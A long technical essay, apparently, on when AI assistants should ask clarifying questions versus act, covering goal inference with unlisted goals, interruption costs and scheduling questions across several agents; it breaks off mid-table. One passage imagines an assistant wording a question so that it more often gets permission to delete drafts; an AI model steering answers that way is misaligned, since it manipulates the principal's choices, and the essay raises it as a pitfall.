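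The program that only shoots helps to separate the two effects. It picks shots from the possible boards, asks nothing, and scores 0.614. The score is 0.685 when shots are chosen by calculation and Llama-4-Scout asks its own mediocre questions, and 0.741 when the questions are better. People did no better than the program that asks nothing, which suggests that their questions only made up for less exact aiming. Human pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher, though this is only a correlation.

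With all three aids, Llama-4-Scout beat people in 82% of comparisons on the same boards and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. The comparison with people is slightly uneven, because human Captains got their answers from human Spotters, who were right 92.5% of the time, while the model Captains got theirs from GPT-5, which was right about 94% of the time. GPT-5 gained little from the aids as a Captain. Newer models have since replaced the models tested, so the differences between aided and unaided play will probably outlast the ranking.

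Grand and colleagues repeated the test with the game *Guess Who?*, using 100 characters, eight questions and a single guess. Seven truthful answers would be enough if every question split the remaining characters evenly. Llama-4-Scout found the right character in 30% of games on its own and in 72% with chosen questions and a calculated guess. GPT-4o improved from 62% to 90%.

The human games also show where the calculation can go wrong. One Captain asked, "Is red close to green?" The Spotter said no, but the researchers who checked the answers all judged that the correct answer was yes. A program has to replace "close" with an exact rule, and the program produced for this question counted ships as close only if they touched. In another game, a Captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical. It wasn't, but the Spotter said yes, and the Captain's next shot hit the green ship. Grand and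 colleagues call this "benevolent lying". Their model treats every wrong answer as a random error, so it would use this one as evidence about the orange ship.

The method also needs a way to randomly sample realistic possibilities. Grand and colleagues could write a program to do this by hand because the rules of Battleship determine which boards can exist. No such rules determine what a principal might want done with a folder, and a question that splits the sampled goals perfectly helps little if the principal's own goal is missing from the sample.

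## What happens when the true goal is not on the list?

Nobody can list every goal a person might express, because people can always add another condition or exception. If there are just 20 details that a principal might or might not want in a cleaned-up folder, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and somebody still has to decide which 20 details to consider. Goals can also gain conditions during the task. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12, and adds "no dairy" only after a clarifying question.

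In an open-ended goal space, the observer has to generate its own list of possible goals, usually with the help of a language model. It can then calculate a question's information gain only over the goals on that list. It also has to generate the questions, so the highest-scoring question is only the best of those it generated.

### Two good questions and a wrong conclusion

Suppose the assistant is considering the same four goals for the folder as before: archiving it, deleting it, sorting it, and making it presentable. It gives each a probability of 0.2 and reserves the other 0.2 for a goal it hasn't thought of. Since it can't predict how a principal with such a goal would answer, it assumes yes and no are equally likely.

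The assistant first asks whether any files should leave the folder. A principal who wants to archive or delete files would say yes, and one with either of the other two goals would say no. The principal says yes, so

P(archive | yes) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4

The probability of deleting also rises to 0.4. The reserve is still 0.2 (0.1/0.5). The assistant then asks whether to keep a copy of the files it removes, and the principal says yes again.

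| Goal | At the start | After the first yes | After the second yes | After both, without a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive finished work | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Delete temporary and duplicate files | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort loose files | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the folder presentable | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A goal not on the list | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |

The two answers removed 1.6 bits of uncertainty but gave no evidence about whether the list was complete, because each yes had a probability of 0.5 whether or not the goal was on the list. Longer lists have the same problem. If the 0.8 were split equally among 1,024 goals, ten questions that each halved the list would bring one goal to 0.8 and leave the reserve at 0.2.

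Suppose the principal actually wants to free disk space before tonight's backup. Both answers were truthful, because files have to go and the principal wants to keep copies. An assistant without a reserve starts with a probability of 0.25 for each listed goal and ends with a probability of 1 that the principal wants the finished work archived. If the archive is on the same disk, moving the files there frees no space. An assistant with a reserve might also choose archiving if it had to act at once, but it would assign a one in five probability to being wrong.

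### Questions that test the list

Before acting, the assistant can ask, "I'd move the finished work to the archive. Is this what you want?" If a principal with an unlisted goal always says no, either answer removes the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the goal is archiving or something unlisted. Without a reserve for unlisted goals, the assistant is already certain that the answer will be yes, so the expected information gain is zero, and an assistant that chose questions only by information gain would have no reason to ask.

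The check can still fail if people agree too readily. If one in ten principals with an unlisted goal says yes anyway, a yes raises the probability of archiving to 0.98 instead of 1.

Suppose that pursuing the wrong goal carries a loss of 10 and each question a loss of 0.6. Acting right after the two halving questions has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Checking first takes one more question, and one time in five the assistant also has to ask what the principal wants instead. If the principal's reply identifies the true goal, the expected loss is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72.

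Halving questions work because the listed goals imply different answers. To test the list itself, the assistant needs a question that they would all lead the principal to answer the same way, such as "Is it all right if the files stay on this disk?" None of the four listed goals gives the principal a reason to say no. Under the same assumption about unlisted goals, if the assistant asks this first, a no raises the reserve from 0.2 to 1 and a yes lowers it to 0.11. The question yields 0.27 bits on average with a reserve and none without one. But an assistant that thinks of asking about disk space could have put that goal on the list. An open question, such as "What should be different when I've finished?", can bring up a goal that the assistant never considered.

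The assistant can also add a "something else" option to a closed question. Suppose it asks whether to remove files, rearrange them or do something else, and a principal with an unlisted goal chooses "something else" 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. If the principal chooses "remove files", the probability reserved for unlisted goals falls from 0.2 to about 0.05. If such principals choose "something else" only 20% of the time, because the other options seem close enough, the same answer lowers it only to 0.17.

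How much probability to reserve for unlisted goals is a judgement, though an assistant could estimate it from how often earlier principals rejected everything on its list. Reserving none is a much stronger judgement, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

### Generating candidates from partial evidence

A reserve warns the observer that a goal may be missing, but the observer still has to come up with that goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled how people do this while watching someone stack lettered blocks. After each action, their model goes through these steps:

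1. It looks at the partial words on the table and proposes N complete words.
2. It gives each new word g a weight of P(g, plans, actions) / Q(g). The numerator measures how probable the word is and how well sensible plans for spelling it explain the actions so far. Q(g) is the probability that the generator would propose that word.
3. It multiplies the weight of each older candidate by the probability of the latest action under that candidate.
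4. It draws N candidates from the whole collection, favouring the heavier ones, and merges duplicates.

Dividing by Q(g) prevents a word from gaining probability merely because it comes to mind easily. The plans then help rule out bad guesses. If someone puts an "i" on top of "nk", "pink" is an obvious candidate. But if they then put a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" loses most of its probability, because someone spelling it would not have covered the "p".

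In the experiment, 100 people each saw eight of 16 scenarios and could add or remove guesses as the tower grew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored how closely each model's guesses matched people's, where 1 means identical distributions. Their model matched people best with only two candidates at a time, scoring 0.35. An exact calculation over the full list of words scored 0.31, and the generator without the filter scored 0.30 with two candidates. Guesses from two halves of the human group scored only 0.44 against each other. People seem to consider a few plausible candidates rather than the full list, although the differences between the models are modest.

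A better generator also made the model more accurate. With two candidates, the model gave the true word an average probability of 0.115 when the generator completed any tower on the table, and 0.163 when it started with the tower the person had just built. With 50 candidates, the figures were 0.160 and 0.176, so a larger sample partly made up for a weak generator. Without the filter, the average probability with the weak generator stayed at about 0.07 however many candidates it produced.

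### Noticing that nothing on the list fits

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, present a method called GOOD that builds a kind of reserve into a conversation. It begins with a single entry, the "Unspecified Goal". After each reply u, a language model role-plays a person with each goal g on the list, and the program calculates L(u | g), how probable the model finds the words of that reply. It turns these likelihoods into probabilities by

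P(g | u) = L(u | g) / Σ L(u | g′)

where the sum runs over the list. This is Bayes' rule with equal priors. For the Unspecified Goal, the model role-plays a person without any particular goal in the prompt. If this explains the reply best, the program asks the model for new candidates. It also removes implausible ones, recalculates the probabilities and acts on the most likely goals. In one of the paper's examples, the list contains cocoa and noodles, and the user asks for "something refreshing". Neither goal explains the reply as well as the Unspecified Goal does, so the program looks for new goals.

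Free-form replies can therefore provide evidence that halving questions do not. Suppose the principal says, "I need room for tonight's backup", and a person with no stated goal is ten times as likely to say this as a person with any of the four listed goals. The reserve then rises from 0.2 to 2/2.8, or 0.71. But GOOD looks for new goals only when the Unspecified Goal ranks first. If archiving were at 0.8 and the reserve at 0.2, GOOD would go ahead and archive.

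In a multiple-choice test, GOOD picked the right answer from 20 rephrased options 94.4% of the time without the Unspecified Goal and 93.2% with it. The extra entry therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, but because the right answer was always on the list, the test doesn't show that the entry can detect when it is missing. Ma and colleagues also tested the full method on simulated shopping and household tasks, with a language model playing the user. Human raters saw no significant improvement over a version that kept no list of goals and used only the conversation.

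Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had earlier addressed the same problem for robots that learn from people's physical corrections, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates the person's goal together with a number β, which measures how well that goal explains what the person does:

P(u | g, β) ∝ exp(β × value of u under g)

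A high β means the person nearly always does what the goal calls for, and β = 0 means the person might as well be acting at random. If β is low even for the best goal on the list, the robot learns little from the correction instead of treating it as strong evidence for that goal.

For the folder, suppose the assistant makes ten trial changes in a copy, and the principal keeps or undoes each one. Archiving is the best goal on the list, but it predicts only six of the ten decisions. If people follow their goal 95% of the time, the likelihood of this pattern is 0.95⁶ × 0.05⁴, or about 0.0000046. If the decisions were random, the likelihood would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, which is more than 200 times as high. The principal may have been careless, but if all four wrong predictions involve large files, a missing goal related to disk space is the better explanation.

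### Ranking goals is easier than finding them

In their later paper, Ma and colleagues treat the goals as a set that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. The new version of GOOD proposes goals after each round and ranks them by having a language model compare two candidates at a time. A candidate with α wins and β losses (a different β from the one above) scores α/(α + β), so nine wins and three losses give 0.75. This score is a win rate rather than the probability that the goal is right, so the best of several wrong candidates can still score high. To guard against this, GOOD gives both candidates a loss when both seem unlikely.

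The paper includes a test with 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included rephrasings of the right answer, pairwise comparison ranked one of them first every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate worked 59–63% of the time. When the program had to generate ten candidates itself, and the right answer might be missing, pairwise comparison was right only 33.3% of the time, about the same as direct prompting. The difficulty of the questions may explain some of the drop, since a model that answered them without any list was right only 36.7% of the time.

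### Choosing questions for generated goals

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, combine generated goals with generated questions. They test the method on the game 20 Questions, where the questioner knows only that the hidden target is, for example, an animal. On each turn, the program does the following:

1. A language model generates a varied batch of at least 15 candidate targets where possible.
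2. For each candidate, the model estimates how probable every earlier answer would have been. The program drops the candidate if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. It also keeps older candidates that fit the latest answer, and gives all the survivors equal probability.
3. The model proposes 15 questions, and the program asks the one with the highest expected information gain.

The program estimates the gain of a question x from the N candidates θ:

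EIG(x) ≈ H(average of P(y | θ, x)) − average of H(P(y | θ, x))

The first term is the current uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the questioner knew the target. If half of the candidates would get a yes with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05, the question scores 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If every candidate would get a yes with probability 0.5, the answer is just as hard to predict, but the question scores 1 − 1 = 0. Asking whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal is close to this second case, because the answer would be uncertain even if the questioner knew who the celebrity was.

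The researchers used 100 targets in each of three categories, and another language model instance answered. With GPT-4o as the questioner, the success rates after 20 questions were as follows.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asks questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The program picks the most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
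| BED-LLM without filtering the candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| The model picks from the generated questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |

Removing the filter hurt performance the most. Language models often propose candidates that contradict earlier answers. For example, GPT-4o-mini proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after being told that the target was male. BED-LLM also prompts the model for a whole batch of candidates at once to get more variety, because when the researchers drew 200 one at a time, most were the same few famous people.

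The filter also makes wrong answers hard to correct. If a wrong answer eliminates the true target, the model may propose the target again, but the program checks it against the same answer and rejects it again. Choudhury and colleagues found that the ranking of five questions in one game was the same with 10 candidates as with 85, but a larger sample from the same model doesn't help if the model never generates the target.

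BED-LLM sets nothing aside for answers missing from its list, but it does check its conclusion. If only one candidate is left, it asks, "Is it X?" A no uses up one of the 20 questions, but BED-LLM takes that answer into account when it generates the next batch of candidates. Without this rule, the question would never be worth asking on information gain alone. But an animal in a guessing game is easier to identify than what a person wants done with a folder, because the animal is fixed and its properties are mostly clear.

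*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a robot that helps someone cook. A language model suggests dishes that fit the person's stated preferences and actions so far. The robot can then ask about food preferences, ingredients or appliances, choosing the question with the highest expected information gain. In 967 simulated trials, the robot's top guess was right at 57.5% of steps without questions and at 75.2% with them, or 78.9% with a larger language model. It asked roughly two questions per meal. Unnecessary steps fell from 4.9 to 4.1, or 3.1 with the larger model.

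When the same system received a list of all 30 possible recipes, it took 1.6 unnecessary steps with questions. When it also had many stored ways of making each recipe, it took none. The robot in the first test had to generate the dishes itself, but the simulated cooks made only familiar types, such as pasta, salad and smoothies. A language model is likely to generate these, so the result is weak evidence about unusual goals. The robot decides whether to ask based on how uncertain it is about the dishes it has generated, so it won't ask if it is confident of one wrong dish.

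### Open and closed questions

A closed question offers a fixed set of answers, while an open question lets people answer in their own words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a language model interviews the user with yes-or-no questions, open questions or difficult examples. In experiments with people, the answers were often more informative than instructions the users had written themselves. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) took a more structured approach. Its method, OPEN, uses a language model to choose the relevant features of a decision and a conventional statistical model to track how much each feature matters to the user. Choudhury and colleagues consider this method well suited to well-bounded problems, but harder to apply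 when the possible goals are many and complex.

Closed questions are easier to score because an observer can work out what it would believe after a yes or a no, but can't list every possible reply to an open question. BED-LLM therefore uses only closed questions. To learn a person's taste in films, it asks five multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as the last option. In tests with 200 user profiles, this method led to better recommendations than letting the model choose questions freely, though the gain was smaller than in 20 Questions. The language model that played the user also rated the films, so the result doesn't show how much real people would like them.

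An open question can reveal much more at once than a halving question. At the start of the folder example, the uncertainty about the four listed goals and the reserve is 2.32 bits. A clear answer in the principal's own words could remove all of it, while a halving question removes 0.8 bits. If a vague answer removes nothing, the open question has the higher expected gain when the principal answers clearly more than 34% of the time. This comparison ignores the extra effort of putting an answer into words.

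None of the newer experiments described here tested open questions directly against closed ones with real users. According to the calculations, an open question is better at the start, when the list is least reliable, or after the principal has rejected the assistant's best guess. Closed questions are better for settling details once the assistant has learned from the principal's own words which goals belong on the list.

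### When the question creates the preference

An open question works badly if the principal doesn't know what to say. Someone who wants a tidy folder may have no view on subfolders, or may recognise a good arrangement without being able to describe one. They might honestly answer "Make it neat", which fits almost every goal on the list. Showing the principal two small examples may help more than asking them to explain further.

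A deeper problem is that the user may not have formed a preference yet. Ma and colleagues cite Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) for the view that people construct preferences over time rather than retrieve them. They also draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes intentions as partial plans that people fill in as they act. The shopper in their example may have wanted a dairy-free cake only after the clarifying question reminded them of a guest's allergy. Li and colleagues' participants also reported that the interviews raised considerations they had not anticipated.

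A question can usefully remind people of something they care about, but it can also influence their answer. Suppose the principal has never thought about the old drafts and says yes to any reasonable suggestion 70% of the time. An assistant that asks "Shall I delete the drafts?" will get permission to delete them 70% of the time, but if it asks "Shall I keep the drafts?" and takes a no as permission to delete, it will get permission only 30% of the time. An assistant that assumes either answer reveals a fixed preference will be much too confident.

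The assistant could ask again with the opposite wording. If the principal says yes to both questions, they probably had no settled preference. But consistent answers don't prove they had one, because people may want to stick to what they said before. In a model with changing goals, like that of Ma and colleagues, an answer is evidence about what the principal wants now, which may differ from what they wanted before the question. To tell whether a question revealed a goal or changed it, the model would also need to predict how each question affects the goal. The original GOOD paper leaves such effects to future work.

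## What does a question cost the person who is asked?

The folder examples used an assumed cost to the principal of 0.6 for every question, whatever its wording or timing. That figure combines several costs that behave differently.

Suppose the principal is writing a letter when the assistant asks whether to delete the old drafts. The principal has to read the question, perhaps look in the folder, reply, and then find their place in the letter again. If they are in a meeting, the question doesn't interrupt them yet, but the assistant's work may stall until they reply. The tenth question of the day may be more tiresome than the first. Some answers also disclose private facts. If the principal explains that the drafts concern a dispute with a colleague, the assistant learns about the dispute, and so can anyone with access to its records.

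Reading time is the easiest burden to estimate. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average silent reading speed of 238 words per minute for adults. At that speed, a 12-word question takes about 3 seconds to read and a 120-word question takes about 30. Interruption is harder to quantify because it affects whatever the person was doing before.

### Measured costs of interruption

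In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a human resources manager answering 12 emails in each of three rounds. In one round, nobody interrupted them. In the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged every two minutes with a question about either human resources or something unrelated, such as the company party. Participants had to respond at once.

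| Average result | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, without the interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure (1–20) | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People answered the emails faster when someone kept interrupting them, and made no more errors, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up and write less to make up for the time they expect to lose. When the questions were related to the task, participants took 11% less time and wrote 7% fewer words, so shorter emails may account for much of the difference in speed. The times also exclude the interruptions, so participants may not have finished the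 whole session sooner. An assistant that judged the burden of its questions by how fast the principal works would wrongly conclude that they impose no burden. Questions about the principal's current task may be no less disruptive than others, because related and unrelated questions had much the same effect.

Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, reported the opposite, with longer task times and no effect on stress. Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, attributes some of the disagreement among these studies to when the interruptions occur.

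In 2004, Adamczyk and Bailey's *If Not Now, When?* tested the timing of interruptions. They had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Then 16 others each did 12 short tasks, which involved correcting a document, summarising a video clip or finding a publication online. In most of the tasks, a full-screen window interrupted them with a news paragraph that they had to pick a title for. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be between steps that most viewers had agreed on, such as just after a correction, and that the worst would be in the middle of a step, such as while someone was typing a correction.

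Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, frustration 49% and time pressure 55%. (The paper's introduction describes the 56% as a reduction from worst to best, but that reduction is only 36%.) Timing had no significant effect on how long people spent on the task or how quickly they returned to it, though the log recorded only whole seconds. Some of the annoyance may come from the study's design, because a full-screen window in the middle of a video also hides the video. Even so, an assistant with other things to do could probably make a question less annoying by holding it until the principal finishes a step.

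### Supervising agents that may need an answer

In both experiments, the interruptions were unrelated to work the person had delegated. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who run several AI coding agents at once, most often three. Requests for clarification and errors needed an immediate response, but the developers missed these signals most often. An agent could sit idle until its developer happened to look at the right window. In a second group of 16 developers, 14 said switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 11 said they missed changes in an agent's status.

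The second group also tried a planning tool and a dashboard that flagged agents waiting for an answer. In 20 minutes, they completed an average of 5.7 of six coding tasks, compared with 4.2 without the tool, and supervised about one more agent at peak. Their sense of control didn't improve significantly. Because the tool also helped divide the work, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from noticing questions sooner.

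People can lose time to an agent's questions before it asks any. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent work in case it went wrong, which felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and some spent longer on it than they intended. They couldn't predict how long a run would take or whether the agent would need them. An agent that asks all its questions at the start, or promises not to ask any for an hour, would remove some of that uncertainty.

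Delaying a question can also make the answer less useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from a task's instructions and supplied it at a chosen point while an agent was working. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use software tools, the success rate (at least one success in three attempts) was 78% when the missing goal arrived after 10% of the expected actions, 50% when it arrived after 30%, and 40% when it never arrived. When the missing piece was an input, such as which data to use, the rate fell more gradually, from 46% at the 10% point to 36% at the halfway point and 25% at the 90% point. That last rate is lower than the 33% for never supplying the input. Each figure rests on at most 28 combinations of task and model, so the small differences may be noise. The drop for missing goals is large enough to matter,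 so an agent that holds a question until a convenient moment to avoid annoying the principal can end up failing the task.

### Putting a number on the cost

The simplest model assigns a fixed penalty to each question. It treats a yes-or-no question and a questionnaire alike, so an assistant can reduce its total penalty by packing five questions into one message. Adding a penalty for each word avoids this. At 0.3 per question plus 0.02 per word, the penalty is 0.54 for a 12-word question and 2.7 for a 120-word one. But the length of a question is a poor guide to the effort of answering it. For example, "Why did you keep these?" is five words long and may take ten minutes to answer.

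Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, treat notifying the person and taking their time to answer as separate burdens. The distinction matters when an agent can withdraw a question after finding the answer itself, because the person has then been notified but doesn't have to answer.

None of these penalties grows as the person tires. If the penalty were 0.6 for the first question and rose by 0.2 with each further one, five questions would total 5.0 instead of 3.0. There is little evidence for choosing the rate of increase. Mark and colleagues found higher stress after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work, and they couldn't say whether people would get used to it or feel steadily worse. Disclosure also needs its own penalty, based on what the answer reveals, because a single word about someone's health may deserve a larger penalty than a page about file names.

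If an assistant sets the cost of a question to zero, it will ask every question whose answer has any value. Twenty questions about file names, each worth 0.05, would improve the result by 1.0 in total if their values add up. If each question costs the principal 0.6, the total cost would be 12.

A wrong guess about the cost does less damage. It changes the decision only if the value of the answer lies between the guessed cost and the true one. In the folder example, the answer about the sorting order was worth 0.5, so an assistant that guesses a cost of 0.3 asks about it and leaves the principal 0.1 worse off. The answer about the drafts was worth 1.6, so an assistant that guesses a cost of 2 doesn't ask and leaves the principal 1.0 worse off. The loss on any single question can't exceed the error in the guess, but the losses add up over hundreds of questions.

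### Searching instead of asking

An agent can often avoid asking by looking for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues study when an agent should do this if several agents work for the same person. In their running example, each agent handles one purchase for a manager and does not know one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Earlier orders may or may not record that requirement.

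In each time period, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the requirement, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working until the reply comes. The manager is available in any period with probability a, and answers at most one question per period. There are four costs: w for each period a task is unfinished, c for each search, κ for sending a question, and η for answering it.

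The records contain the requirement with probability p. If they do, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The numerator is the probability of k failures followed by a success, and the denominator is the probability of k failures in a row. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.3. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.15/0.7, or about 0.21.

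| Failed searches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the records contain the answer | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Probability that the next search succeeds | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

An agent with no other work left needs two thresholds, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching after it has asked. The second is simpler. If the manager is unavailable, another search is worthwhile as long as

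q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

because a success saves the manager the answer and saves an expected wait of 1/a periods. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the bracket is 3, so the agent continues while q(k) is above 0.033. It therefore stops after five failures.

The threshold for asking depends on κ, which the agent incurs only if it asks. With the same numbers, the agent should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. When notifying the manager is a small burden, the agent should send the question first and search while waiting. When the burden is very large, the agent should search longer before asking than it would afterwards.

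### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that having something useful to do in the meantime can make an agent ask its question sooner. In their example, w, κ and η are all 1, c is 0.1, a and p are both 0.5, and a single search shows whether the records contain the answer.

An agent with no other work should search before it asks, because the expected cost is 3.1 if it searches first and 3.3 if it asks first. If it searches first, the period adds 1 and the search adds 0.1. Half the time the search fails, which adds a further 4: 1 for the notification, 1 for the answer and 2 for the expected wait. If it asks first, the notification and the period add 1 each. Half the time the manager is available and answers, which adds 1. Otherwise the agent searches, which adds 0.1, and if the search fails, it faces an expected 3 more. The same calculation with one unit of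 work left gives the second row.

| Expected total cost | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent can do its remaining work while the manager answers, but not while it searches. The extra unit of work therefore favors asking at once over searching first. The difference is small here, and the agent switches to asking at once only if p is between 0.42 and 0.525. With repeated searches, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues examined.

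The option of withdrawing a question has a similar effect. If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, it would search first, at a cost of 3.60. Letting it keep searching after it asks lowers the total to 3.55 but raises the manager's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use a person's attention. However, the manager's share of the cost, for notifications and answers, rises from 1.00 to 1.75 in this example, while the project saves 0.80 in delay and searching. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many minutes of delay a minute of the manager's attention is worth, which is an input to the model.

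### When several agents share one person

When several agents question the same person, answering one also delays the answers to the others. Wang and colleagues prove that if each question gets a priority score based only on its own task, no such score makes answering the highest first always optimal. Their proof uses three tasks and a manager who is always available.

Task A is urgent, with w = 4, and a search would find its requirement with probability 0.75. Task B has w = 1, and a search would succeed with probability 0.1. Task C has w = 0.5, and only the manager can resolve it. Each search costs 0.01, and each notification or answer costs 0.05.

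| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only tasks A and B, the manager should answer A first. Once C is added, the manager should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. If the manager answers A first, B's search will probably fail and C has to wait behind B, so C adds 1.55 to the total. If the manager answers B first, A's search will probably succeed and C can go next, so C adds only 1.225. A score computed separately for A and B would rank them the same way with or without C.

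Finding the exact best plan takes too long for large groups, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves each task on its own and each pair of tasks exactly. The price of shared attention for a pair is the extra cost when both tasks share one person instead of having one each. If the manager is available half the time and two tasks with w = 4 and w = 1 both need an answer, the second waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. The policy estimates future cost by adding the tasks' separate costs and all the pair prices. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost. The policy is optimal when at most two requirements are missing, and its cost is at most twice the optimum once no search can succeed.

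The researchers tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, varying the amount of other work, the manager's availability, and the cost and success of searching. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above in the worst case. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. These three rules are easy to beat because they ignore most of the information in the model. A version that treated each agent's task separately, and so set the price of shared attention to zero, came closer on average, at 1.24% above the optimum, but its worst case was 21% above. Including the price helped more in larger groups, reducing cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

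In a further test, language model agents made simulated purchases with a scripted manager. When searches were expensive and the manager was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less than the version without a price for shared attention, though the saving varied widely over the ten runs (standard deviation 27.2%). There was no saving when searches were expensive and the manager was always available.

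The assumption that matters most is that every answer is correct. Suppose instead that the manager's answer is wrong 10% of the time and that each mistake costs 10, which adds an expected cost of 1 to every answer. For the agent with one unit of other work, asking at once leads to an answer 75% of the time and now costs 4.30, while searching first costs 4.10, so asking at once is no longer better. If the records were just as unreliable, both totals would be 1 higher than they were without errors, and asking would be better again. The comparison therefore depends on whether the manager or the records are wrong more often.

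In this model, an agent also can't act on a guess and repair the result later, and the manager never answers several questions in one sitting, as many people would. The agents know p, α and a. Wrong estimates of these raised the average gap to at most 0.74% and the gap in the worst single case to 10.3%, but Wang and colleagues didn't test wrong values for κ and η, which may be harder to estimate. The model's search cost covers only computing and tools. A personal assistant might search someone's emails and calendar, and some people would rather answer a question than have an agent read them.

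### When being asked does the person good

In all of these models, a question is a burden. Semafor's *Jack Clark* (2026) reports a different view from Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who spoke at an Aspen Institute event in June 2026. The company's chatbot, Claude, had started to ask users clarifying questions. Clark thought this makes people "engage their brain more" and gives them back some control. He said later chatbots might even withhold a response until users contribute ideas of their own, though Anthropic had no plans for this. Semafor replied that users are unlikely to want more friction. The article gives no measurements for either claim.

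Pu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a study in which 16 people used an agent with and without a side panel that showed decisions the agent had made on its own and suggested directions to explore. With the panel, participants noticed gaps in their instructions and considered alternatives they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, but they also reported a higher mental workload. They welcomed the extra thinking about the problem, but not the effort of interpreting the suggestions and relating them to the main conversation. People could ignore the panel, as the earlier interviewees had wanted, so its benefits may not carry over to questions that people must answer before the work continues.

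The benefit of making the principal think is easy to add to the calculation. The question about the order of the files is worth 0.5 and costs 0.6, so it would become worth asking if thinking about the order were worth more than 0.1 to the principal. But an assistant that counts this benefit could justify almost any question. Someone who delegated the sorting of files probably did so to avoid thinking about it, while someone planning a report may be glad of a question about who will read it. If such questions were optional, the principal's choice of which to answer would give the assistant some evidence of which ones are worth asking.

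## When should an assistant ask, and when should it act and accept correction?

An assistant that is unsure what the principal wants can ask, or it can act, show the principal the result, and fix whatever they object to. The assistant can learn as much from a correction as from an answer, and the principal only has to correct it if something is wrong.

The assistant should therefore ask when

expected value after the answer − cost of the exchange > value of acting now

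If the assistant's action is final, it should ask whenever the value of information exceeds the effort of reading and answering the question. If the principal can correct the action, the value of acting now also includes the expected improvement from a correction, minus the effort of making it. This makes acting now more valuable, so the assistant should ask less often.

### Corrections in the folder example

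Suppose the penalty to the principal for making a correction is 0.8, slightly more than the 0.6 for answering a question, because they first have to notice the mistake. The other numbers are the same as before.

| Choice made without asking | Chance that it is wrong | Cost if it is wrong | Expected cost | Cost of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
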